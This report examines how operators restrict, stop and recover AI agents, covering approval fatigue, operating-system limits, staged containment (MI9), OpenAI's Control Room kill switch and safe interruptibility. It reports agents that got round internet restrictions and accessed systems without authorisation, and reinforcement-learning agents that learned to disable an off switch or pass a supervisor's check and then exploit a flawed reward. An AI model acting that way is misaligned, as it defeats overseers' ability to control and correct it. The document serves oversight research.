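Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 15 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions in every group, including 94 per cent where people approved each action and 97 per cent with automated review. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

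Participants mostly chose not to decide in advance, setting 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, they had approved 133 when prompted.

Both actions that read private information were overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked them without affecting any necessary task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. If all 35 had, another 36 actions would have failed, and the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40 to 54 per cent, about the same as with automated review. But participants didn't know what the assistant would try to do, and "ask" must have looked like the careful choice.

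The high approval rate under standing rules is harder to explain. It may arise partly because people who chose "never" for private information no longer had such prompts to refuse, but that cannot explain why more overreach went ahead overall.

"Overreach" in this study also means going beyond the assigned task, not necessarily doing harm. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and in every group at least 84 per cent of those asked approved it. Nobody's money or messages were at risk. Yan had added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The experiment provides little evidence of how well automated review detects overreach, because the model had flagged all seven actions before the study began and every participant in that group saw the same decisions.

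### Approval fatigue and automated review

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, so a programmer could see many prompts in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by isolating the agent's tools, which takes work to set up, or by switching off permission checks, which is usually unsafe.

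Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users adapted. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among newer users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

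Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting suggest that much of the watching had little to do with safety. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). The data come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, and Claude classified the reasons.

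In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure does not by itself prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99 per cent of prompts if 99 out of 100 were for safe commands.

According to the developer blog Hyrax, Anthropic showed 1,053 testers a prompt for a dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) blocked it. The automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action blocked 60 per cent of overreach, but they saw only 18 prompts, and each prompt described its action in plain language.

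Automated review also makes mistakes. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports other tests by Anthropic in which the reviewer missed 17 per cent of actions that went too far and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary ones. If 20 of an agent's 10,000 actions were dangerous, a reviewer with those error rates would let through about 3 of the 20 and block about 40 safe actions. People who caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions would let through about 17 of the 20. If they also had to approve every action the reviewer had passed, and their mistakes were independent of its mistakes, the share of dangerous actions missed would fall only from 17 to about 15 per cent.

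These are a company's tests of its own product, and good results for coding commands may not carry over to payments or medical records. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow a risky action when the user's intention is unclear or when the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. The reviewer is also a model, so text that misleads the agent might mislead the reviewer too, much as one bad calibration can affect all four channels of a reactor's protection system.

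The other objection is that automated review can let an action go ahead without the user learning that there was a decision to make, as happened with the email draft, whereas a prompt at least shows that a decision is needed. People can't correct a reviewer that they don't know is operating, which is a good reason to require a visible setting for each tool and a log of what the reviewer allowed. But people catch so few dangerous commands that this is a weak reason to go back to prompting for everything.

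Human approval is more useful when it is rare. Anthropic's usage study estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions requested through its programming interface were irreversible. If only those needed approval, an agent taking 10 actions a minute would produce about five prompts an hour, few enough for someone to read. Automated review could handle the rest, and a "deny" rule could block whatever the task never needs without prompting anyone. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and could not see everything that happened after each one. An operator would also have to require approval for actions that are reversible but disruptive, such as taking a website offline.

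### Limits in the operating system

A person or an automated reviewer normally sees an agent's request before it runs. But an approved request can start a script, which may start other programs and open files not named in the request. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead places limits on the agent in the Linux operating system, which handles file access and network traffic for every program on the machine.

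Before a task begins, a person lists the files and folders to protect. A model may suggest a setting for each, but the person makes the final choice:

- **allow** adds no restriction;
- **deny** blocks the agent from opening, changing, renaming or deleting the file;
- **no_egress** lets the agent read the file, but afterwards it cannot send anything over the network.

ContractWarden holds the agent's first program until all the rules are in place. If any part of the set-up fails, the program never starts.

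The no_egress restriction spreads with the data. If an agent reads a payroll file with this setting and writes a summary, and a second agent reads the summary, both agents lose network access. The system checks again when an agent sends data, so the restriction also covers connections the agent opened before reading the file.

Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties of ContractWarden 30 times each, and all 570 runs met their criteria. ContractWarden slowed programs that constantly open and read files by about 12 to 13 per cent on a virtual machine and 36 to 62 per cent on a faster physical one. ActPlane, an earlier system of the same kind, slowed them more on both machines. It also passed the tests for only 9 of the 19 properties, but the comparison favours ContractWarden because Cui and colleagues chose properties to match their own design and tested each one on ActPlane only once.

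The tests did not cover realistic agent work, heavy network use or several agents working at once, and the speed tests used one computer of each kind. They also did not cover whether people choose the right settings, and Yan's results give some reason to doubt that people do. The system doesn't protect files that nobody listed or cover every way that programs can exchange data, and it cannot withstand an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel. It can also restrict too much, because it treats a program that could have written protected data to a file as if it had.

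Lifting a restriction is the least developed part of the design. Removing a no_egress rule affects only later reads, so an agent that has already read the file stays cut off from the network. This prevents the agent from clearing its own restriction, but the operator cannot clear it either. Cui and colleagues leave a trusted release mechanism to future work. Someone who marks the wrong file can correct the rule for the next task, but must end the current task and check which of its output files still carry the restriction.

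## Staged containment and stopping a running agent

An agent that loses one permission can keep running with the rest, and an operator who suspects a fault may not yet know which permissions to withdraw. Staged containment lets the operator start with mild restrictions and tighten them in steps as evidence accumulates. Similarly, in a chemical plant, a high-level alarm sounds before the feed valve closes.

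*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at the bank Barclays, describes one such scheme in detail. It has four levels: closer monitoring, a block on new plans, the loss of selected tools, and isolation. Termination is a last resort, and pausing is not a separate level. The table below gives pausing, termination and approval their own stages. It uses the invoice agent again, and its triggers and people are illustrative, not part of MI9.

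| Stage | Example of a trigger | What keeps working | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The agent pays suppliers faster than usual | Everything | The employee supervising the task |
| Approval for more actions | It proposes a payment to a new bank account | Reading and drafting, while payments wait | The same employee, after reviewing the held payments |
| Loss of chosen tools | It tries to pay more than its limit | Any work that needs only the other tools | The manager responsible for the agent |
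| Isolation | It tries to use an account unrelated to its task | The model and harness, with simulated tools | The security team |
| Pause | Staff cannot explain an alert | Nothing, but the agent's state survives | The manager and the security team together |
| Termination | It gets round a restriction | Nothing, and unsaved state is lost | Nobody; staff have to start a new run |

In May 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the guidance.

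### What each stage cannot prevent

Closer monitoring records more of what the agent does and brings in a person at chosen points. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a version in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token (word fragment) it outputs and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Monitoring cannot stop the action it records. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, warned in August 2026 that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough.

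When more actions require approval, each one waits until a person has looked at it, but people approve most of what they see. MI9's block on new plans requires fewer human decisions. The agent finishes its current task but cannot set itself another goal until someone has reviewed its work. This helps if the agent is wandering from its assignment, but not if the current task is the harmful one.

When an agent loses a tool, MI9 can substitute a safer version, such as read-only access to a database. The invoice agent could still match invoices to orders. It might also try to finish the job another way, such as by emailing a colleague to request the payment. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) warn in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that constraints can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated, so the operator should watch the remaining tools more closely after removing one.

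In isolation, the agent's tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect, so staff can see what the agent would have done. If an agent "paid" 30 suppliers in isolation, its memory may still list those payments after staff lift the restriction, and it will then leave the suppliers unpaid. Staff have to discard what the agent stored during isolation before they reconnect its tools.

A pause preserves the agent's state, but bills still fall due and prices still change. An agent that resumes on Monday with bank details it read on Friday may pay a closed account. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access that year to a model that could work for long periods, after it had failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI restored limited access at first, and only after it had built new tests, added monitoring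 of whole sequences of actions and given users more control.

Termination ends the run, so it is closer to disabling an agent than to restricting it. It can fail because many computer systems automatically restart a program that stops unexpectedly, and the agent may just come back without its recent memory. Whoever terminates an agent also has to turn off the automatic restart.

### How MI9 chooses a stage

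MI9 responds more strictly to a given violation if the agent has more freedom. It measures this with an Agency-Risk Index covering autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent carries over from one session to the next). Each of these has four criteria, which staff score from 0 to 3:

*index = average of (autonomy total ÷ 12), (adaptability total ÷ 12) and (continuity total ÷ 12)*

Suppose the invoice agent scores 6 for autonomy, 3 for adaptability and 6 for continuity. Its index is (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50) ÷ 3, or 0.42, which puts it in the second of four tiers. If the company lets it revise its own plans and pay invoices without approval, its autonomy score might rise to 10. That would raise the index to 0.53 and move the agent to the third tier.

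Because the weights are equal, an agent with the maximum score for autonomy and zero for everything else gets only 0.33, which puts it in the second tier even though it needs nobody's permission for anything it does. MI9 partly makes up for this by also scoring the setting, including how much money is at risk and how hard recovery would be.

An agent can trigger a restriction by using a permission that does not fit its current goal, as when a retail banking agent starts configuring computer systems. It can also trigger one by performing steps in a forbidden order. In one example, MI9 reports a violation if no manager approves a bank transfer within 60 seconds after it starts. By then the money may already be gone, unless something else holds the transfer.

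The third kind is drift, a change in behaviour while the goal stays the same. MI9 compares the agent's recent mix of actions with its usual mix, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

*divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)*

Here *p* is the usual share of each action, *q* is the recent share, and *m* is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they share no actions. If the invoice agent's actions are usually 60 per cent reading, 30 per cent checking and 10 per cent paying, and this changes to 40, 10 and 50 per cent, the divergence is about 0.16. A month-end payment run might cause the same change, so Wang and colleagues treat drift as a reason for closer monitoring or review, not as a violation in itself.

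They also give sample thresholds for an investment bank. A trading agent gets closer monitoring if it strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy, loses tools if it attempts an unauthorised trade, and goes into isolation if its position passes 150 per cent of the limit. If the deviations were normally distributed, about 5 per cent of readings would cross the lowest threshold by chance, and independent checks once a minute would produce about 18 alerts in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. Closer monitoring therefore has to take little effort and be easy to lift. Isolation begins only when the agent is already 50 per cent over its limit, so the system that accepts its orders should refuse any that would take the position above 100 per cent.

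### How well MI9 worked in tests

Wang and colleagues used 1,033 invented scenarios to compare MI9 with the monitoring tools OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, each paired with a separate, existing policy checker.

| | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Violations with an early warning | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 58% | 12% | 2% |

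The last row matters most for containment. MI9 detected nearly every violation but blocked fewer than six in ten.

Even these figures come from a simulation in which Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and scored the results. The two systems compared with MI9 did not receive records of the agent's plans and memory, where Wang and colleagues place most of the violations, so they had little chance of matching it. Only 9 of the 1,033 scenarios involved an agent gaining extra privileges, one of the main dangers the scheme is meant to address. The evaluation also did not measure whether staff could return a contained agent to work, or whether a partial restriction spared the people who relied on the agent from disruption, which are the main arguments for containing an agent in stages.

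Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 needs trials with live agents, and that it can monitor less of an agent whose software does not expose its intermediate steps. They also accept that MI9 may miss a violation if records of the agent's actions arrive too late and out of order, because they consider stopping legitimate work by mistake to be often the worse error. This approach suits routine office work better than payments or deletions, and some operators would choose the opposite, a fail-closed design.

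### Judging an action by what came before

MI9's rule about bank transfers depends on the order of events. Kaptein and colleagues argue that most of the violations companies worry about do too. Reading a customer database and sending an email outside the company are both ordinary work, but an agent that reads the database and then sends the email may be leaking data. An ordinary permission allows or forbids each action separately.

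A path-based policy takes the agent's history into account. Kaptein and colleagues define it as a function:

*chance of a violation = policy(agent, actions so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)*

The function is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same estimate. A policy for an agent with permission to read payroll files and send email might give these results:

| Actions so far | Proposed action | Ordinary permission | Path-based policy |
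|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Email the supplier | allow | allow |
| Read the payroll file | Email the payroll manager | allow | allow |
| Read the payroll file | Email the supplier | allow | hold for approval |
| Read the payroll file; a manager approved this email | Email the supplier | allow | allow |

The operating-system rule that cuts off an agent's network access after it reads a protected file is a simple policy of this kind. It treats every later message alike, but a fuller policy could distinguish the payroll manager from the supplier.

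Human approval becomes one step in the path, and the policy determines when to ask for it and what the reviewer sees. This addresses a weakness of approval prompts, which can leave out context the reviewer needs. Someone who sees only "Email the supplier?" has no reason to refuse, so the prompt should also show that the agent read the payroll file ten minutes earlier.

Some violations involve two agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, but together they may pass information about the deal to the trading side. Detecting this requires a record that covers both agents.

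Kaptein and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments. Someone has to write the policies and estimate the chances of a violation, which may be harder than the notation makes it look. Paths can also grow to thousands of steps, and an agent that has read something sensitive early in a long run may have to wait for approval for nearly everything it does afterwards. Splitting the work into shorter runs would help, as long as the agent's stored memory does not carry the payroll data from one run to the next.

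### Sub-agents and shared credentials

A restriction on an agent must also apply to its sub-agents (the agents it has started), just as revocation must also cover the credentials it has passed on. If the invoice agent loses the payment tool but a sub-agent keeps it, the invoice agent can ask the sub-agent to make the payment. This can happen even if the invoice agent isn't trying to evade the restriction, because it normally delegates work to whichever agent has the right tool.

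MI9 records which agent started which, so a restriction on a parent can extend to its sub-agents. The restriction has to cover sub-agents that do not exist yet, or the parent could start another with full access. A violation by a sub-agent can also lead to closer monitoring of its parent, which may have given a bad instruction. In one of MI9's examples, a trading agent starts sub-agents at three times its usual rate, and MI9 withdraws its write access and switches it to simulated trading.

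When several agents share a key, the payment service cannot identify which agent sent a request, so the operator may have to revoke the key and stop them all to stop one. Staff can then get the others working again by issuing a separate key to each agent they have checked.

### A thirty-minute rule and a delayed stop

In August 2026, OpenAI published a rule for its research on advanced models, after agents in one of its tests had broken into another company's systems. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert, which calls in the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause" the activity.

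The rule rightly requires a pause when there is doubt, but it relies on people to carry it out. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company halts the process immediately after 30 minutes, which is stronger than OpenAI's own wording. The 30 minutes also start only when an alert is issued. OpenAI aims to issue that alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone met the targets.

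A month later, stopping an agent took far longer. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring detected this about 15 minutes afterwards, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. NDTV reports that the reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, although staff had expected it to, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

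Detection and the start of the review took 18 minutes, so most of the delay came after a person knew about the alert. The August rule called for a pause by about minute 45 if this was a highest-priority alert, but it may not have been. OpenAI later found similar cases that its monitoring had not flagged at the expected severity. In some, the agent had reached the outside service but had not obtained the information it was looking for, and this failure was taken as a sign that it had not reached the service.

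Reviewers who expect an automatic stop can respond more slowly than they would without one, because they have less reason to act themselves. A display that shows "stop ordered" separately from "stopped" would remedy this, and would have helped the North Anna crew in 2007. An automatic timer would go further by stopping the run at 30 minutes unless someone had cleared the alert. It would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but for a training run that usually does far less harm than letting a real intrusion continue.

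### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a new stop mechanism, called Control Room, on 9 November 2026. It acts on the inference engines, the software and processors that run the models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) follows one research job through the process:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment. The job's code registers with Control Room under an approved safety case, a documented justification for running it, and receives a job identifier.
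2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request to an inference engine with that identifier.
3. Before running the model, the engine asks Control Room whether the job still has authorisation.
4. If the answer is yes, the engine runs the model and returns the output.
5. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The job's code may ask for more output, but the engine checks again, receives a denial and refuses.

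The stop does not depend on the job's own code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) gives OpenAI's reason, which is that research code is scattered among many teams and changes often, while the engines share a few uniform code paths. A switch in the power line to a reactor's control rods has the same advantage.

Each job has one identifier that covers every model and engine it uses, so stopping the job also stops the sub-agents running under it. A sub-agent registered as a separate job would need its own stop order.

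Control Room is fail-closed. If it breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it works again. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports that this applied at launch to research on the most advanced models and was to cover the rest within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system. One fault in Control Room can halt all the research it covers, which gives the company a strong reason to keep it reliable.

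OpenAI says a model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after a stop order. The delay comes from caching, which the system needs to handle the volume of requests. An agent that requests an action every five seconds could request seven more before the stop took hold. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

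The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the company has published no independent test results and has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts led to a stop. The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order, after any alert and review. If the alert took 30 minutes and the review another 30, the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of the total time.

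Control Room could have made a large difference in the September case if the monitor had triggered the stop itself, which the new system allows. The run might then have ended about 16 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot. The faster switch would have changed little if the monitor had rated the alert too low or left the decision to a confused reviewer.

Stopping model output also leaves other programs running. A script the agent started earlier may keep copying files because it no longer needs the model. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not the models OpenAI provides to customers. OpenAI has separate ways to take those models out of service, but a company that runs its own agent on one of them still needs its own way to stop the agent.

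### What a stop leaves behind

Even an instant stop acts only on what the agent has yet to do. Suppose the invoice agent requests a payment of £480 at 14:00:00, and the payment service accepts it one second later. At 14:00:05 an operator stops the agent. The service sends the money at 14:00:10, exactly as instructed. Recovering it depends on how far the payment has travelled:

| Where the payment is when the agent stops | What could still prevent or repair the loss |
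|---|---|
| Waiting in the harness | The operator clears the harness's queue |
| Accepted by the payment service but not sent | The operator cancels it with the service |
| Sent to the bank | The company asks the bank to recall it, and the bank may be unable to |
| In the recipient's account | The company asks for a refund, and the recipient may refuse |

The stop can also cause a duplicate payment. If the stop comes after the service has accepted the instruction but before the agent receives confirmation, the agent may treat the payment as failed when it resumes and send it again. Engineers prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the service rejects a repeat.

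Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's files, memory and place in its task. Restoring a checkpoint reverses only what the copy covers, which can make matters worse. If an agent saves a checkpoint, makes 70 payments and then stops, restoring the checkpoint erases its memory of the payments, but the money has still left the account. When the agent resumes, it may make all 70 payments again. The record of payments therefore has to be kept outside the checkpoint, and the agent should read it before doing anything else.

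The checkpoint must also predate the fault. If an agent reads a misleading document at 13:40 and monitoring raises an alert at 13:55, the copy from 13:50 already contains the document. Staff who keep only the latest copy may restore the problem along with the work. Mediafax reports that, after the September incident, OpenAI will not put the affected model back into training and plans to use a new run.

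Undoing a change is more precise than restoring a checkpoint because it reverses only that change. It requires a record of the old value and has to account for later edits. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's address and an employee then adds a phone number to the same entry. Restoring the whole entry would erase the phone number, so the operator should restore only the address.

When nobody can reverse an action, another action may offset it. Engineers call this a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment or a correction for a false email. It usually takes money or effort and may need another party's consent. The order of steps also matters. Staff should put an invoice on hold until the refund arrives, because someone may pay it a second time if they mark it as unpaid sooner. A person or a simple fixed program should do this work rather than the agent that made the mistake,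 at least until someone has found the cause.

Some effects cannot be undone by any of these methods. Deleting a confidential file, for example, does not erase what a recipient has already read. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened some private files, though Australian authorities said the files contained no individual personal data. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered the access 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September. By then the run had ended and the portal belonged to someone else, so OpenAI could only tell the people affected. It has since notified dozens of organisations about its agents' effects on their systems.

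Before anything goes wrong, MI9 rates recovery as easy, as needing manual work, or as impossible, and the rating helps determine how strictly to respond. This is sensible because an operator can watch a draft-editing agent for another ten minutes but should pause a record-deleting agent at the first doubt.

### Stopping an agent that others rely on

The NCSC published interim advice on agents in August 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that it calls for sandboxing (confining an agent to an environment that limits what it can reach), human oversight and tight access controls. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt the agent immediately if someone detects or reports an incident. The NCSC also wants organisations to make their agents' activity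 easy for others to identify. An outsider who notices strange requests then knows whom to call, and that call may be the fastest way for the operator to learn that it needs to stop the agent.

Wang and colleagues urge caution in using such a switch. Suppose a trading agent buys £1 million of shares and is about to make a second trade that would offset a fall in their price. If an operator terminates the agent between the two trades and the shares drop 3 per cent, the company loses £30,000. Stopping an agent that monitors risk could leave a whole trading desk without supervision. Partial restriction might let the trading agent complete trades that reduce its exposure while blocking any that add to it.

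The choice between a full stop and a partial restriction depends heavily on whether the restriction will hold. Suppose staff need an hour to investigate an alert and think there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent is seriously faulty. A faulty agent with full access could do £500,000 of damage in that time. A full stop costs £2,000 in lost work. A partial restriction costs £500 and, if it holds, limits the damage to £20,000.

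| Response | Lost work | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | £0 | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| Full stop | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 |
| Partial restriction that always holds | £500 | £1,000 | £1,500 |
| Partial restriction that a faulty agent gets round 1 time in 10 | £500 | £3,400 | £3,900 |

Partial restriction is the best choice if it always holds, but not once its chance of failure passes about 2 per cent. An operator will rarely know the chance that precisely. If the agent has already got round one control, the operator should assume that it could get round another and stop the agent completely. Partial restriction makes more sense when the fault is confined to one tool and a separate system enforces the block.

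OpenAI used both approaches after the July incident. It first paused all advanced-model research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume, and moved safety research to the more secure environments first. Because all these runs were paused at the start, nobody had to work out which ones were safe while the danger was greatest.

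A full stop is less disruptive if something else can take over. The trading desk could keep a simple program that only closes positions, or a trader who practises closing them by hand often enough to be quick. Without such a substitute, the operator may hesitate to use the switch that the NCSC recommends, because the desk will depend too heavily on the agent.

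## What a learning system learns from being overridden

When an operator stops an agent that learns from experience, the stop becomes part of that experience, so the agent may not behave as before when it is restarted, though operators usually expect it to. It may start to avoid situations in which operators stop it, or to seek them out, and this behavior can continue long after the operator has lifted the restriction.

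Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action in some state, and the environment returns a reward (a number) and a new state. The algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links states to actions, to increase the total reward. Many algorithms do this by estimating a value for each action, which is the total reward expected to follow it. After each step they move the old estimate towards a new one, the reward just received plus the value of what comes next. Algorithms define "what comes next" differently, so an override can teach them different things.

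### A short route and a long one

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes. The long route always gives a reward of 7. The short route leads to a gate, where the robot can "go on" for a reward of 10 or "stop" for a reward of 0. When the robot chooses "go on", an operator changes the action to "stop" half the time.

An algorithm called Q-learning values the short route by the best action available at the gate. Sarsa, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that it learns from, uses the action that actually follows:

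*Q-learning: short route = max(10, 0) = 10*

*Sarsa: short route = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5*

The robot keeps to the short route under Q-learning and switches to the long one under Sarsa. In both cases, the log is assumed to record the operator's "stop" as a stop. If it instead records "go on" followed by a reward of zero, as though the robot's own action had failed, the average reward for "go on" falls to 5 and the robot switches to the long route under both algorithms.

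| What the log records after an override | Value of "go on" | Q-learning's value for the short route | Sarsa's value for the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| "Go on", with a reward of 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the overrides end next month, the short route will again give a reward of 10 every time. A robot that has switched routes will rarely take the short one, so it may need a long time to learn this.

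### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it is raining, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. This cuts the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

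They want an agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Their definition has a rule for when an interruption may start, a policy that the agent must follow during it (such as standing still), and a cap on the probability that an interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any such rule and policy, designers can choose caps that rise towards 1 while

*value of the best policy − value of the learned policy → 0*

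Both values are calculated as if there were no further interruptions, starting from the situations the agent reached while people were interrupting it. A weaker version requires only that the gap between them, averaged over time, shrink to zero.

The cap is the chance that the agent stops once somebody has pressed the button. It has to start below 1 because an agent that is always stopped at the same point never learns what lies beyond it. One formula sets the cap at 1 − *c*/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a state, with *c* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1, the button does nothing on the first visit, works half the time on the fourth, and works 90 per cent of the time on the hundredth. If *c* is 0.1, it works 90 per cent of the time on the first visit, but the agent gets a tenth as many chances to learn. Few engineers would accept an emergency stop that fails one time in ten, so this kind of training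 belongs in a simulator or with interruptions that can safely fail.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that unmodified Q-learning is safely interruptible and unmodified Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, one action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, while another gives 1 but leads to a state where people can interrupt the agent. If each reward counts half as much as the one before it, the first action is worth 1.8 in total and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. When interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second action's value falls to 1.75 or less. Sarsa then settles on the first action and remains 0.2 short of the best policy, however long it trains.

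A small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. The delivery robot would then value the short route at 10. Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weaker property for an idealised agent that can learn any environment that involves no chance and that a computer could simulate. Nobody could build that agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a capable enough learner must resist interruption.

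The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa rest on demanding assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so the theorems don't cover a robot that can fall down the stairs and break. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and the reward must correctly describe the task. Even then, the theorems don't guarantee how an agent will behave after its first hundred overrides, because they describe only the end result of learning. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the harder case of several agents learning at once, where interrupting one agent can change what the others experience.

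The decision to interrupt must also depend only on what the agent observes of the state. This is the assumption real operators are most likely to break, because they often step in after noticing something the agent has missed. Suppose a lorry blocks the short route half the time, the robot cannot detect it, and a collision would give a reward of −40. The operator stops the robot whenever the lorry is there. Every completed trip gives a reward of 10, so Q-learning estimates the route's value as 10. Without the operator, the route's value would be ½ × 10 − ½ × 40, or −15.

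Deleting the interrupted trips from the log would produce the same error, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that such deletions are likely to bias learning. An agent that ignores overrides when learning has no incentive to resist them, but it also learns nothing from what the operator saw, so it is safe only while the operator is still there to intervene.

### Experiments with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, treat an override as one of many things, such as a software constraint or a damaged motor, that can make an agent's executed action differ from the one it chose. They tested Q-learning, an evolution strategy (which tries many slightly different policies and favours those that earn the most reward), and two forms of Sarsa. "Empirical" Sarsa learns from the next action that was carried out, and "virtual" Sarsa learns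 from the one its own policy would have chosen.

In the main test, an agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10 per cent of the time it got the opposite of its choice. Completing the task honestly paid 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward paid 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before any real task, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor replaced the agent's real action with "abort", which paid −3. The last column below follows from these payoffs.

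| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. An honest agent that chose reality would have averaged 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by passing the supervisor's check and then exploiting the flaw in the real task. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that these two are preferable because their behaviour makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

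Two further tests used small grids. In one, the agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it on the way to its goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that takes changes to its actions into account does so whether an operator or the whisky causes them.

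Designers can get the right behaviour in both grids by choosing which action to log. If the log records the drunken agent's intended move, Q-learning treats the stumble as a consequence of drinking and learns to avoid the whisky. For an override, the log should record the action that was carried out. A useful log therefore records the intended action, the executed action and the reason they differ, so developers can decide later which action to train on.

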